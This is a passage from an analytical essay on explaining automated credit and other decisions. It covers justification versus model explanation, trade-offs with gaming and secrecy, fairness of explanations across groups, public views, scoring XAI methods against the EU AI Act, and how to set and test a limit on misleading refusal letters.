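The namesake error partly supports Karlan and Kugelberg, since a copy of the bank's data would reveal it. But whether rare cases can justify a right to an explanation depends on how hard the explanations are to provide. The fictional bank could explain every refusal in a few sentences, and it cannot know in advance which refusals are mistaken. Karlan and Kugelberg's argument is stronger against requiring explanations from a bank whose model can be explained only with expensive and unreliable methods.

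### Górski's case for justification

In August 2026, Górski argued that refused borrowers need a justification of the decision more than an account of the model's workings. His argument has three premises:

1. "Explanation" is a technical term that arose from the needs of AI developers.
2. Consumers need knowledge they can act on, so that they can understand the system and protect their interests.
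3. The raw output of explanation methods does not give them this knowledge, and neither does a bare statement that the bank used AI.

He concludes that the legal right to an explanation should include a justification. The justification would set out the facts of the case and the relevant law and contract terms, then give a logical argument from them to the decision.

Górski compares the bank to a judge. People expect a judge to give reasons based on law, not to report which neurons fired or how their mind wandered during the case. A Polish judge who relies on an expert cannot justify a judgment merely by saying that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet a similar standard.

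The fictional bank might write that its records show debts equal to 45% of income and two missed payments, that under its policy this combination is a sign that further debt would be unaffordable, and that the law requires it to assess affordability. The applicant could then dispute the records, the policy or the interpretation of the law, which a table of SHAP values would not let them do.

The second premise is hard to deny, but the other two are too broad. Wachter and colleagues designed counterfactual explanations for people affected by decisions, not for developers. These explanations describe how the model works, yet they can help someone spot an error in their data. The argument therefore supports adding a justification to an account of the model, but not omitting that account.

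#### Can a justification hide the real reason?

A bank can justify a decision afterwards and leave out what caused it. Suppose its model also uses postcodes, which partly reveal ethnicity, and the applicant would have been accepted but for their postcode. A letter about debt and missed payments could still cite true facts, a real policy and valid law. An appeal that considered only the letter would uphold the refusal, even if the bank had lent to people with the same finances in other districts.

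Górski could reply that judges may also have hidden motives, and that appeal courts still test their stated reasons. But a bank can rerun its model with a different postcode, and it is reasonable to require this check even though nobody can rerun a judge with the defendant's ethnicity changed.

Górski warns that language models could produce "seemingly convincing" justifications and that they sometimes invent facts, so he proposes supporting them with logical rules about how the scoring system works. Such rules could prevent false statements, but a letter could still give one true reason and omit another.

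Two tests would make this harder. The bank could change each fact it cites and rerun the model to see whether the fact mattered. It could also check whether other applicants with the same cited facts got the same decision. The postcode letter would fail the second test. If a letter passed both, the bank would also have better evidence that it describes the procedure "actually applied", as EU law requires.

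Buijsman instead suggests using opaque AI only in roles where a person can explain the final decision without referring to the AI. A loan officer who decided from the applicant's records before seeing the AI's score would be more likely to give the real reasons for the decision. An officer who read the score first might not know how much it had influenced them.

### Three conflicts between values

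#### Openness and gaming

If the bank tells applicants that its debt-ratio threshold is 0.40, the fictional applicant, who owes 13.5 thousand, could borrow 1.5 thousand from a relative, use it to reduce their recorded debt to 12 thousand, and leave the new loan off the application. Their ratio would fall from 0.45 to 0.40 and their score would rise by 18 points to 36, although they would owe as much as before. They would still be refused, but a similar applicant who started with a score of 32 or more would get the loan.

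Vredenburgh discusses this problem using university rankings that treat recreational facilities as a sign of student welfare. A university can build a gym to climb the ranking without making its students better off. She would tell people what causes the desired outcome, so that they improve that instead of the proxy. This is good advice for applicants, but a lender usually also has to disclose the factors it used.

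The bank could often reduce gaming by improving the rule, for example by asking about private loans and averaging debt over a year. If it kept the threshold secret instead, honest applicants would not know how much debt to repay. The case for secrecy is stronger in fraud detection, where people who learn the rule can use it to avoid getting caught.

#### Disclosure, trade secrets and privacy

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a system that evaluated teachers and helped the city decide whom to dismiss. A private company had developed the complex, proprietary model. According to Vredenburgh, teachers could not find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. The company's commercial interest in secrecy seems a weak reason to leave them without an explanation, particularly since the city could have made disclosure a condition of the contract.

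US courts have accepted secrecy in a more serious setting. Górski describes a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, in which the courts accepted the lack of an explanation where the decision had a separate rationale. The defendant could examine that rationale but could not check whether the secret calculation behind the score was sound. Giving the model to a court or regulator in confidence, as EU law now allows, would at least let someone check the calculation.

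Privacy is a different problem because it protects people other than the company. A dismissed teacher who suspected unfair treatment might want to see colleagues' scores and their pupils' results. An independent auditor could instead compare these and publish only the overall pattern. A teacher who wanted to know how to improve would not need anyone else's data, so the bank or city should establish what the explanation is for before deciding what to disclose.

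#### Simplicity and completeness

When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received refusals that gave the reason as "failure to cooperate". Before then, they could call a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing. The notices were simple but didn't show applicants what to fix. A complete account of the rules would have included that information, but many applicants would have struggled to find it.

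Vredenburgh sees a dilemma because simple explanations can leave out what people need, detailed ones can be too hard to use, and writing a personal explanation for everyone can cost too much. She proposes that organisations describe their rules in general terms and that people have free access to experts who can help them apply those rules, as an Indiana caseworker did.

Vredenburgh suggests explaining complex algorithms with simpler rules that approximate them, and considers such explanations "both possible and cheap". The evidence on post hoc methods makes this look optimistic, because producing an explanation takes much less work than showing that it is accurate. She accepts that some processes may be too complex to describe well. She would prohibit such a process if it distributes serious harms or things people are entitled to and people cannot learn how to comply with its rules. She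 would allow more general explanations for benefits that people compete for, provided everyone is about equally well informed.

The fictional bank could avoid most of the dilemma by putting the main reasons and the combined penalty in its letter, offering the full calculation on request, and giving the phone number of someone who can explain it.

### Worse explanations for some groups

An organisation can choose a suitable kind of explanation and still explain its decisions less accurately to some people. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, cites a 2020 study by Begley and colleagues which found that explanations were systematically worse for demographic minorities. Van den Bulck and colleagues' tests of letters written by language models suggest a similar problem.

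An average error rate can hide this problem. The fictional bank's limit was five false letters in a sample of 500. Suppose 450 of the letters go to a majority group and one of them is false, while 50 go to a minority and four of them are false. The bank meets its limit, but the error rate is 0.2% for the majority and 8% for the minority. To detect such a gap reliably, the bank would need to check enough letters from each group.

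Popoola and Sheppard also propose a broader standard. People who are alike in every relevant respect should receive explanations with the same distribution, whichever group they belong to:

P(E(X) ∈ · | X_rel = x, A = a) = P(E(X) ∈ · | X_rel = x, A = b)

Here E(X) is the explanation, X_rel is the relevant information about the person, and a and b are two groups. In their hypothetical example, two applicants have the same finances and both get loans. The explanations show that debt counted more heavily against one applicant and income counted more in favour of the other, a difference that comparing approvals would not reveal.

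If explanations differ between groups but are faithful to the model, the fault is in the model. A bank that made the explanations match without changing the model would meet a standard of equal content by concealing the unequal treatment. Requiring explanations to be equally accurate across groups is therefore safer than requiring equal content. Popoola and Sheppard add that all groups should be equally able to understand and act on the explanations they receive, and say that no existing metric measures this.

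### Who should decide, and what do people want?

Lenders have a financial interest in these choices. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute describes an experiment in which some participants' pay gave them the same incentives as a lender. When explanations could reveal discrimination, these participants were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip them than people with neutral pay. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers replaced demographic information with arbitrary details. These results are a reason not to leave the choice entirely to lenders.

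The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What do the public think about AI?* (2023) argues that decisions about AI are not legitimate without the views of the people most affected. Its later UK survey with the Alan Turing Institute, *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), found that 62% of people thought an explanation should always accompany an automated decision, and only 8% thought accuracy was more important. Among people aged 55 and over, the most popular view was that humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them. People aged 18 to 34 were more willing to accept explanations only sometimes.

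Members of the UK public reached different conclusions when they had more time and specific choices. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each jury had 18 members, broadly representative of England's population, who heard from experts and deliberated for five days. They then chose between three hypothetical systems in four situations.

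| Situation | Full explanation, less accurate than human experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 votes | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors mostly wanted to save lives and avoid wasting kidneys. One compared a kidney match to a lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". In recruitment, accuracy mattered less to them because they did not think there was necessarily one best person for a job. They also wanted rejected applicants to learn how to improve. In criminal justice, they valued explanations as a way to expose bias and help offenders change.

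Jurors and survey respondents answered different questions. Survey respondents considered automated decisions in general, without being told of any gain in accuracy, while jurors knew what each system would achieve. Many survey answers may also have been first impressions. NatCen's *How does the public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)?* reports that only 24% of UK adults had heard of AI being used to assess loan eligibility, and 18% of its use in welfare assessments.

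The jury evidence also has limits. In the medical cases, the witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, but in the other two cases they were people who would use the systems, not people subject to them. The juries also disagreed about recruitment, with Manchester's votes split evenly between the three systems and 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors choosing the middle one. Neither jury considered loans, and the trade-off the organisers imposed between accuracy and explainability may be much smaller in practice, since readable credit models can be nearly as accurate as opaque ones.

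Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that policymakers should consider separate rules for different fields instead of a single rule for all AI decisions. Juries could help write these rules. For *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) ran a jury in Brussels on how an AI system should distribute electricity during shortages, as an alternative to leaving AI ethics to experts.

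A jury's majority should not settle everything. Of the 36 UK jurors, 31 chose the unexplained system for strokes, but ten said it was at least fairly important for a patient to receive an explanation. A hospital could use the more accurate system, as the majority preferred, and still tell patients who ask what data it used, how often it is wrong and who can review the result.

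## Turning risk appetite and legal duties into a choice of method

A citizens' jury can say how much explanation a patient or a job applicant should get, and a bank's board can say how many bad explanations it will accept. Regulators and researchers have published several procedures for choosing a method that fits both answers and the law. These procedures start from different questions and can lead to different methods for explaining the same refused loan.

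### Four published procedures

Guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) and the Alan Turing Institute divides the work into six tasks. In *Task 1*, before designing or buying a system, an organisation decides what people need to know. It gives priority to the rationale for a decision and to who is responsible for it, then adds other kinds of explanation to suit the sector and the possible impact on the person. Bias is the main worry with a tool that filters job applications, so the ICO adds an explanation of fairness. For a tool that helps radiologists find cancer, it adds one about safety and performance. A luxury retailer that uses AI to sort complaints owes its customers far less explanation than a hospital that uses AI to sort critically ill patients.

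The ICO wants organisations to document these choices and their reasons, and admits that choosing is "not an exact science". The ICO's task covers what information to give, but not whether to provide it with SHAP, a counterfactual or a readable formula.

*XAI Desiderata for Ethical AI* (Němeček, Krutský and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a choice of method. It lists six desirable properties, and which matter most depends on what the system is used for and who reads the explanation. Faithfulness always matters. If the system controls access to something, such as a loan, the paper adds verifiability (an expert can compare the explanation with what they already know) and actionability (the explanation suggests what to change). A refused applicant also needs an intuitive explanation. The other two properties are stability, which the paper calls robustness, and the ability to explain large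 models in a reasonable time. The organisation then looks for the method that has most of the properties that matter in its case.

The design of the model can limit which explanation methods are available. In their example, a school wants software that detects cheating in exams. If a neural network judges the video directly, heat maps may be the only option. If one part of the system extracts facial features and another judges from them, the school could use counterfactuals. An organisation therefore does better to choose the model and the explanation method together.

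Němeček and colleagues link stability to deployers and safety-critical systems, but not to refused applicants. This omission is hard to defend, because an applicant who gets one set of reasons in the refusal letter and a different set on appeal does not know which to dispute.

Fresz and colleagues start from the law and find that each field requires explanations with different properties. Under data protection law, the applicant has to understand a decision well enough to object to it. Under German company law, directors who rely on outside advice must check whether it is plausible, and the paper argues that this applies to a model's advice too. Under product safety law, a manufacturer has to find defects. Applicants and directors need a method that gives the same explanation every time, but a manufacturer can use an inconsistent one, since running it repeatedly may reveal more defects. A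 director also needs an explanation that can be stored and produced in court.

Fresz and colleagues therefore recommend attributions for directors, attributions together with counterfactuals for applicants, and readable models or global explanations for safety. They think a counterfactual alone gives an applicant too little information about how the system reached the decision. All three fields require faithfulness, which most methods cannot guarantee. They suggest checking instead whether several methods agree, though they accept that agreement does not prove an explanation correct.

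*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) goes furthest by scoring each method against each legal provision. The table applies the four procedures to the refused loan.

| Procedure | Result for the refused applicant |
|---|---|
| ICO | Rationale and responsibility, probably with explanations of data and fairness |
| Němeček and colleagues | Any method that is faithful, verifiable, actionable and intuitive |
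| Fresz and colleagues | Attributions together with counterfactuals |
| Sovrano and colleagues | SHAP, with Anchors second |

### Scoring ten methods against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues found more than 100 explanation methods in 30 surveys and focused on ten widely used ones. They scored each method on seven properties, from 1 (the method lacks the property) to 5 (it has the property fully). Their legal expert then worked out which properties each provision of the AI Act requires.

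For Article 86, the affected person's right to an explanation, the team requires five properties in three categories:

- **Faithfulness:** the explanation names only real influences and misses none.
- **Robustness:** it is stable and resists manipulation. Resistance is only partly required, so it counts half as much as stability.
- **Brevity:** it mentions few factors.

The article itself does not mention stability or brevity, so these requirements are the team's interpretation. The score is the average of the three categories, with each mark divided by 5. SHAP's marks give:

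- faithfulness: (1.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.0
- robustness: (0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 1.5 = 0.8
- brevity: 0.6
- score: (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.80.

Anchors, which looks for a short condition under which the model almost always decides the same way, gets:

- faithfulness: (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.70
- robustness: (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) / 1.5 = 0.33
- brevity: 1.0
- score: (0.70 + 0.33 + 1.0) / 3 = 0.68.

The team published only the three highest scores, but the others can be calculated with the same formula. RuleSHAP and RuleFit summarise a model as if-then rules, which RuleSHAP uses SHAP to help choose. CEM searches for the smallest set of facts whose presence or absence explains a decision. DiCE produces several different counterfactuals, and ICE draws a curve showing how one person's result changes with one input. The tenth method, the partial dependence plot, averages such curves over many people. It doesn't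 explain individual decisions, so the team excluded it for Article 86.

| Method | Only real influences | No missed influences | Stability | Resists manipulation | Brevity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 |
| CEM | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| ICE | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.57 |
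| RuleFit | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.53 |
| Decision tree imitating the model | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.46 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.40 |

Anchors comes second because its perfect score for brevity makes up for the lowest possible score for stability, even though the team treats stability as mandatory. But brevity adds no value if the explanation changes when the bank reruns the method.

Setting a minimum for each property prevents this kind of compensation. If a method must score at least 3 on all five properties, only SHAP and RuleSHAP remain. Anchors, CEM and DiCE fail on stability, and ICE and RuleFit fail on brevity. With a minimum of 4, no method remains, because SHAP scores only 3 for brevity.

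#### How much the marks can bear

The marks are expert judgements, not measurements. Sovrano and colleagues had ChatGPT draft them, then reviewed the research literature and changed every one. They say the results can help people choose promising methods but don't prove compliance, and warn that the marks only compare the ten methods with one another.

The team varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 and found that the rankings did not change. It did not vary the marks, which matter more. If RuleSHAP's stability mark rose from 3 to 4, its score would be 0.71 and it would overtake Anchors.

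SHAP's marks assume exact calculation. The sampled version can give the same applicant different reasons on different runs, so a bank using it might reasonably mark its stability as 2. SHAP would then fall below a minimum of 3 for stability, but its average would be 0.71, still the highest in the table.

The choice of properties also favours SHAP. None of the seven properties covers whether the applicant can act on the explanation, which Němeček and colleagues consider essential for someone refused a loan. Adding this property would probably help DiCE, whose counterfactuals at least describe changes that would reverse the decision. Because the team excluded models that people can read directly, a bank cannot use the resulting ranking to decide whether it needs a post hoc method at all.

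One method rarely serves every audience, as the scores for other provisions show. Article 11 requires documentation of the whole model before anyone uses it, so methods that explain only single decisions, such as LIME and DiCE, are unsuitable. SHAP still scores highest, at 0.76, but the partial dependence plot, which was useless for Article 86, comes third at 0.70. Sovrano and colleagues suggest keeping a detailed SHAP analysis in the technical file and giving readers a simpler summary. This is sensible if the organisation also tests the summary.

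### Rating each right separately

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), published by the European Commission's research directorate in May 2026, contains a method for assessing risks to fundamental rights that uses no averages. The method is meant for researchers who apply for EU funding and is not official EU guidance.

*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the assessor rates the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high, based on the likelihood of harm, the number of people exposed, the severity of the harm and how difficult it is to reverse. The assessor does not assign numerical scores or average across rights. If a lending system posed a low risk to privacy and to freedom of expression but a very high risk of discrimination, scoring those levels as 1, 1 and 4 would give an average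 of 2, or "medium", which would hide the very high risk of discrimination.

Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, had already argued that a composite index across rights conflicts with the law. A bank that discriminated against an applicant could not defend itself in court by showing how well it had protected their privacy.

The same reasoning applies to explanations wherever the law imposes separate requirements. A letter has to be both accurate and intelligible, and extra clarity does not make up for a false reason. Averages are reasonable only for comparing methods that already meet every minimum requirement.

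From 2 December 2027, Article 27 of the AI Act will require some deployers, including banks that use high-risk AI for credit scoring, to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, invites comments on the draft questionnaire until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to complete the questionnaire before they start using a system, update it when circumstances change, and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. A bank could use the same exercise to decide what its explanations must achieve, since how easily someone can correct an error depends partly on whether they can discover it.

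### A procedure for choosing

These proposals can be combined into seven steps. The published procedures cover parts of the first four steps but give little guidance on how to set a limit on misleading explanations or test whether a method meets it.

1. **List the audiences and duties.** For each audience, write down what it will do with the explanation and which laws apply.
2. **Turn each legal duty into a minimum.** Fresz and colleagues note that the law provides only minimum requirements. An organisation's risk appetite can lead it to do more, but never less.
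3. **Set a tolerance for misleading explanations.** Define "misleading" first, in terms that a tester can apply to a single letter.
4. **Exclude methods that cannot meet a minimum.** Consider readable models alongside post hoc methods, and do not let a strength in one property make up for a failure in another.
5. **Test the remaining methods on real cases.** If several pass, choose between them according to what the audience needs and what they cost.
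6. **Record the reasons.** Include the rejected methods, the test results and the settings, such as the reference case.
7. **Decline to automate if nothing passes.** A deadline or a signed contract does not make an inadequate explanation adequate.

The second step limits what a board may decide. The board can choose whether to offer applicants the full calculation, a telephone adviser or advice on how to qualify next year, where the law requires none of these, but it cannot approve false reasons on the grounds that accurate ones would cost too much.

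Setting a tolerance above zero in the third step means expecting some misleading letters, but it does not excuse any of them. Staff should use the limit only to decide when to stop and repair the system, and it should cover only errors that nobody has yet identified. If the bank discovers that every self-employed applicant receives the same false reason, it should fix the fault immediately, even if the total is within the limit.

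### Setting and testing the limit

Suppose the fictional bank refuses 10,000 applications a year and its board will accept at most 50 misleading explanations. The limit is then 50 / 10,000 = 0.5%.

The bank might call a letter misleading if it does any of the following:

- names a factor that did not lower the applicant's score
- leaves out a factor that lowered the score more than one it names
- describes a change that would not reverse the decision, though the letter says it would.

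A tester can check all three by changing the applicant's data and rerunning the model. Checking the second also requires a fixed rule for measuring each factor's effect, including how to treat penalties that two factors cause together.

To see how many letters the bank must test, suppose the true rate of misleading letters is 0.5%. The chance that *n* randomly chosen letters are all sound is then 0.995ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* reaches 598. If the bank tests about 600 letters and finds no failures, it can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.5%. Testing 50 letters would show little, because a method that misled one applicant in 100 would pass 61% of the time.

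Requiring zero failures can also lead the bank to reject a good method. If the true rate is 0.1%, or ten misleading letters a year, a sample of 600 still has a 45% chance of containing at least one misleading letter. The bank can reduce this risk by testing more letters and allowing a failure or two, while keeping the same 95% confidence.

| Failures allowed | Letters to test | Chance that a method with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
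|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 600 | 55% |
| 1 | about 950 | 75% |
| 2 | about 1,260 | 87% |

The bank has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it tests 600 letters, finds one failure and only then decides to continue to 950, it gives a bad method a second chance to pass. After repairing a method, the bank also needs a new sample, because passing on the old one might show only that staff fixed those particular letters.

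If a tester needs 20 minutes per letter, 600 letters take 200 hours. A program can do much of this work if the bank can rerun the model. The bank should draw the sample at random from real refusals and add a separate set of difficult cases, such as applicants just above and below a threshold. The difficult cases help to find faults, but counting them in the main sample would exaggerate the error rate.

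The overall rate can be acceptable even if one group receives worse letters, so the bank needs to sample about 600 letters to each group to establish the same limit for that group. If a minority makes up 10% of refusals, a general sample of 600 will include only about 60 letters to its members.

Monitoring after launch can reveal a problem, but a quarter without an alarm is weak evidence that the rate of false letters is within the limit. In the earlier example of a quarterly check, the bank would investigate if more than five letters in a sample of 500 cited a false factor. Even if 1.5% of all letters did so, three times the limit used here, about one sample in four would contain five or fewer and trigger no investigation.

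### The steps applied to the loan

The fictional bank's formula has only three inputs, which makes most of the choice of method easy. The bank's explanations are for the applicant, the loan officer, the validator and the regulator. EU law requires the bank to give the applicant at least an intelligible account of the procedure it actually applied.

LIME fails at the exclusion step because, with the wide setting used earlier, it calculated a score of 23 for an applicant whose score was 18. SHAP could give exact shares, but the bank would have to defend the reference case and the way SHAP divides the combined penalty. A single counterfactual would leave out inputs that affected the score.

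The formula itself passes. A letter could give the pass mark and every step from the 50 starting points to the final 18, including the combined penalty and the threshold that triggers it. The letter has room for all of this, so the bank does not have to select two main reasons. A program can check all 10,000 letters against the formula, so the bank does not need a sample.

This check would not catch missed payments recorded against the wrong person, so the bank needs a separate limit on data errors. It could test whether it meets that limit by comparing a sample of files with the original payment records. The letter should also give the lender and date of each missed payment so that the applicant can recognise one that is not theirs.

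Now suppose the bank wants a more accurate model that nobody can read. It calculates SHAP values exactly, fixes the reference case in advance and tests 600 letters, allowing no failures. Four turn out to be misleading. The method has failed, and the bank has three options:

- repair the method and test it on 600 new letters
- keep the readable formula
- let the model approve applications automatically, but have a loan officer decide the rest.

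The last option avoids automated refusals only if the officer really decides. An officer who knows that the model approved none of the applications under review may assume that they are all bad risks. The bank could reduce this effect by mixing in some applications that the model would have approved, and by hiding the score until the officer has recorded a view and the reasons for it.

### A medical imaging tool

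A hospital that uses AI to help find cancer in scans can follow the same steps and reach a very different result. The main audience for the explanation is the radiologist, who reads it before deciding. The patient, the hospital's safety team and the regulator need other information. Under the ICO's guidance, the hospital would prioritise safety and performance, along with rationale and responsibility. Němeček and colleagues class medical diagnosis as safety-critical and would add stability and verifiability.

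No readable model works well on scans, so the hospital can't use one as the bank did. Heat maps are the obvious alternative. The main danger is that both the tool and the radiologist overlook a cancer, and a limit on inaccurate heat maps would not address it. The hospital should therefore base its risk tolerance on how well the tool and the radiologist perform together.

To test the heat map, the hospital could collect 200 scans that it knows the tool misread. Radiologists would read half with the tool's output alone and half with the map as well. If they corrected 60 of the 100 errors without the map and 55 with it, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the hospital would have no evidence that the map helps. It might do better to spend the money on a second radiologist who reads difficult scans without seeing the tool's output.

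The hospital would still owe patients an explanation. It could tell them that a tool took part, who made the final decision, how often the tool misses cancers in similar patients and how to ask for another opinion. None of this requires a method such as SHAP. For product safety in general, Fresz and colleagues recommend combining documentation with several kinds of explanation when no readable model is available, because current methods are better at revealing defects than at proving their absence.

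| | Loan refusal | Cancer detection |
|---|---|---|
| Main reader | Applicant, after the decision | Radiologist, before the decision |
| Most serious failure | A false reason, or a true one that hides false data | A missed cancer |
| What the tolerance limits | Misleading letters | Errors that remain after the radiologist's review |
| Best test | Compare letters with the model | Measure how many known errors radiologists correct |
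| Likely choice | Readable formula, with data the applicant can check | Validation by patient group and independent second readings |

### Who bears the risk

Risk appetite normally concerns an organisation's own aims and losses. When a bank sets a limit for explanations, however, applicants suffer most of the harm if a letter is wrong. They may pay off the wrong debt, miss an error in their file or give up on a home they could have bought.

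If a bank counts only the losses in its own accounts, a careless limit can look rational. Suppose a better method would cost the bank €20,000 a year and prevent 40 misleading letters. If each letter costs the bank €100 in complaints, the method saves it only €4,000 and seems a waste of money. But if each letter also costs the applicant an average of €1,000, the total saving is €44,000, more than twice the cost of the method.

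Legal liability only partly corrects this. German company law gives directors a personal reason to check the advice they rely on, but as Fresz and colleagues explain, a claim against a director compensates the company for its loss, not the applicant. To be compensated, applicants would have to rely on other laws, and someone would first have to discover that the letter was misleading.

Rights assessments help by starting from the harm to applicants, rating how many people are exposed, how severe the harm is and how hard it is to reverse. But the bank still makes these ratings. It could ask consumer organisations or a panel of past applicants to comment on the proposed limit, and it could publish the limit and the test results. The panel could not lower a legal minimum, but it could tell the board which errors hurt applicants most. A wrongly ordered list of reasons might matter little to them,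 while a letter that hid a false bankruptcy record could matter a great deal, so the bank might set separate limits for the two.

### Evidence that only the provider holds

A deployer needs evidence to test explanations, and the system's provider often holds much of it. Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026) describes AI-assisted decisions as chains of models, data sources, software, business rules and human actions, often controlled by different organisations. The law may require one of these organisations to explain a decision that it cannot reconstruct.

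Ordinary logs often do not solve this. Piernot notes that companies commonly record what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but not the model version, the prompt, the documents the system retrieved, the thresholds or the later processing that shaped the result. For example, a bank might buy its scores from a provider and log only "income 30, debt ratio 0.45, two missed payments, score 18". If the applicant complains six months later, after the provider has replaced the model, the bank may be unable to discover that a penalty applied to debt ratios above 0.40, because rerunning the application would explain the new model instead of the one that produced the score.

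Mantelero's 2024 paper treats the management of risk as a task that provider and deployer share. The provider knows how it designed and tested the system, while the deployer knows who will be subject to it and what happens to them afterwards. Neither can carry out the seven steps alone. Before buying a system, the deployer should therefore make the provider agree to:

- keep each version of the model for as long as applicants can challenge its decisions
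- let the deployer rerun that version with altered data
- disclose the thresholds, the settings and the reference case behind any attribution
- give notice of updates early enough for the deployer to test them
- supply the same information to a court or regulator in confidence if it is a trade secret.

Deployers need notice of updates because evidence from one version may not apply to the next. If the provider changes the model every month and the bank tests 600 letters each time, the bank will test 7,200 letters a year to safeguard 10,000 refusals. It could negotiate fewer updates or automate the tests. If a provider refuses both access and notice, the deployer cannot complete the fifth step, which is a reason to buy a different system or not to automate.

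A small employer or public agency may have too little bargaining power to get such terms. Buyers could negotiate together or demand results from an independent tester. Either would help, but a deployer would still have to test the system on its own cases, because a method that accurately explains decisions about one lender's applicants may fail on another's.

### How organisations choose in practice

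Surveys suggest few organisations work this carefully. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) reports on FT Longitude's survey of 300 banking executives in 31 countries in June and July 2026. Sixty-three per cent would consider less transparent AI if it performed better, but only 18% said their banks had fully operational, embedded governance processes for AI models. Even if all of that 18% were also in the 63%, the remaining 45% would consider less transparent AI without having such processes in place.

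The decisions at stake are becoming more important. Ten per cent of the executives said their banks already let AI make credit or risk decisions autonomously at scale, and 76% expected this within five years. The software company SAS announced the results in *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026), whose headline includes the phrase "even if they can't explain them".

SAS and Microsoft, which sponsored the survey, sell AI products to banks and benefit if banks believe they are behind on AI or its governance. An executive who would "consider" less transparent AI might also reject it after seeing the legal requirements. Still, the question is framed as if a bank can trade transparency for performance. That trade is legitimate only above the legal minimum for transparency, and the answers do not show how many executives had that limit in mind.

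Outside banking, FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, found that providers' efforts to reduce risks were fragmented and that nobody had shown how well they worked. The agency based its report on interviews with developers, vendors and users of AI in education, employment, migration, law enforcement and public benefits (Riehle, 2026, *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems*). It wants clear and consistent guidance on rights assessments. It also wants a broad definition of AI, because even simple systems can discriminate. A bank that chooses a readable formula should therefore still test it for discrimination.

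Fresz and colleagues report from a related study that practitioners in safety and certification find explanation methods useful for spotting errors in models but do not expect them to settle whether a system is fit to certify.
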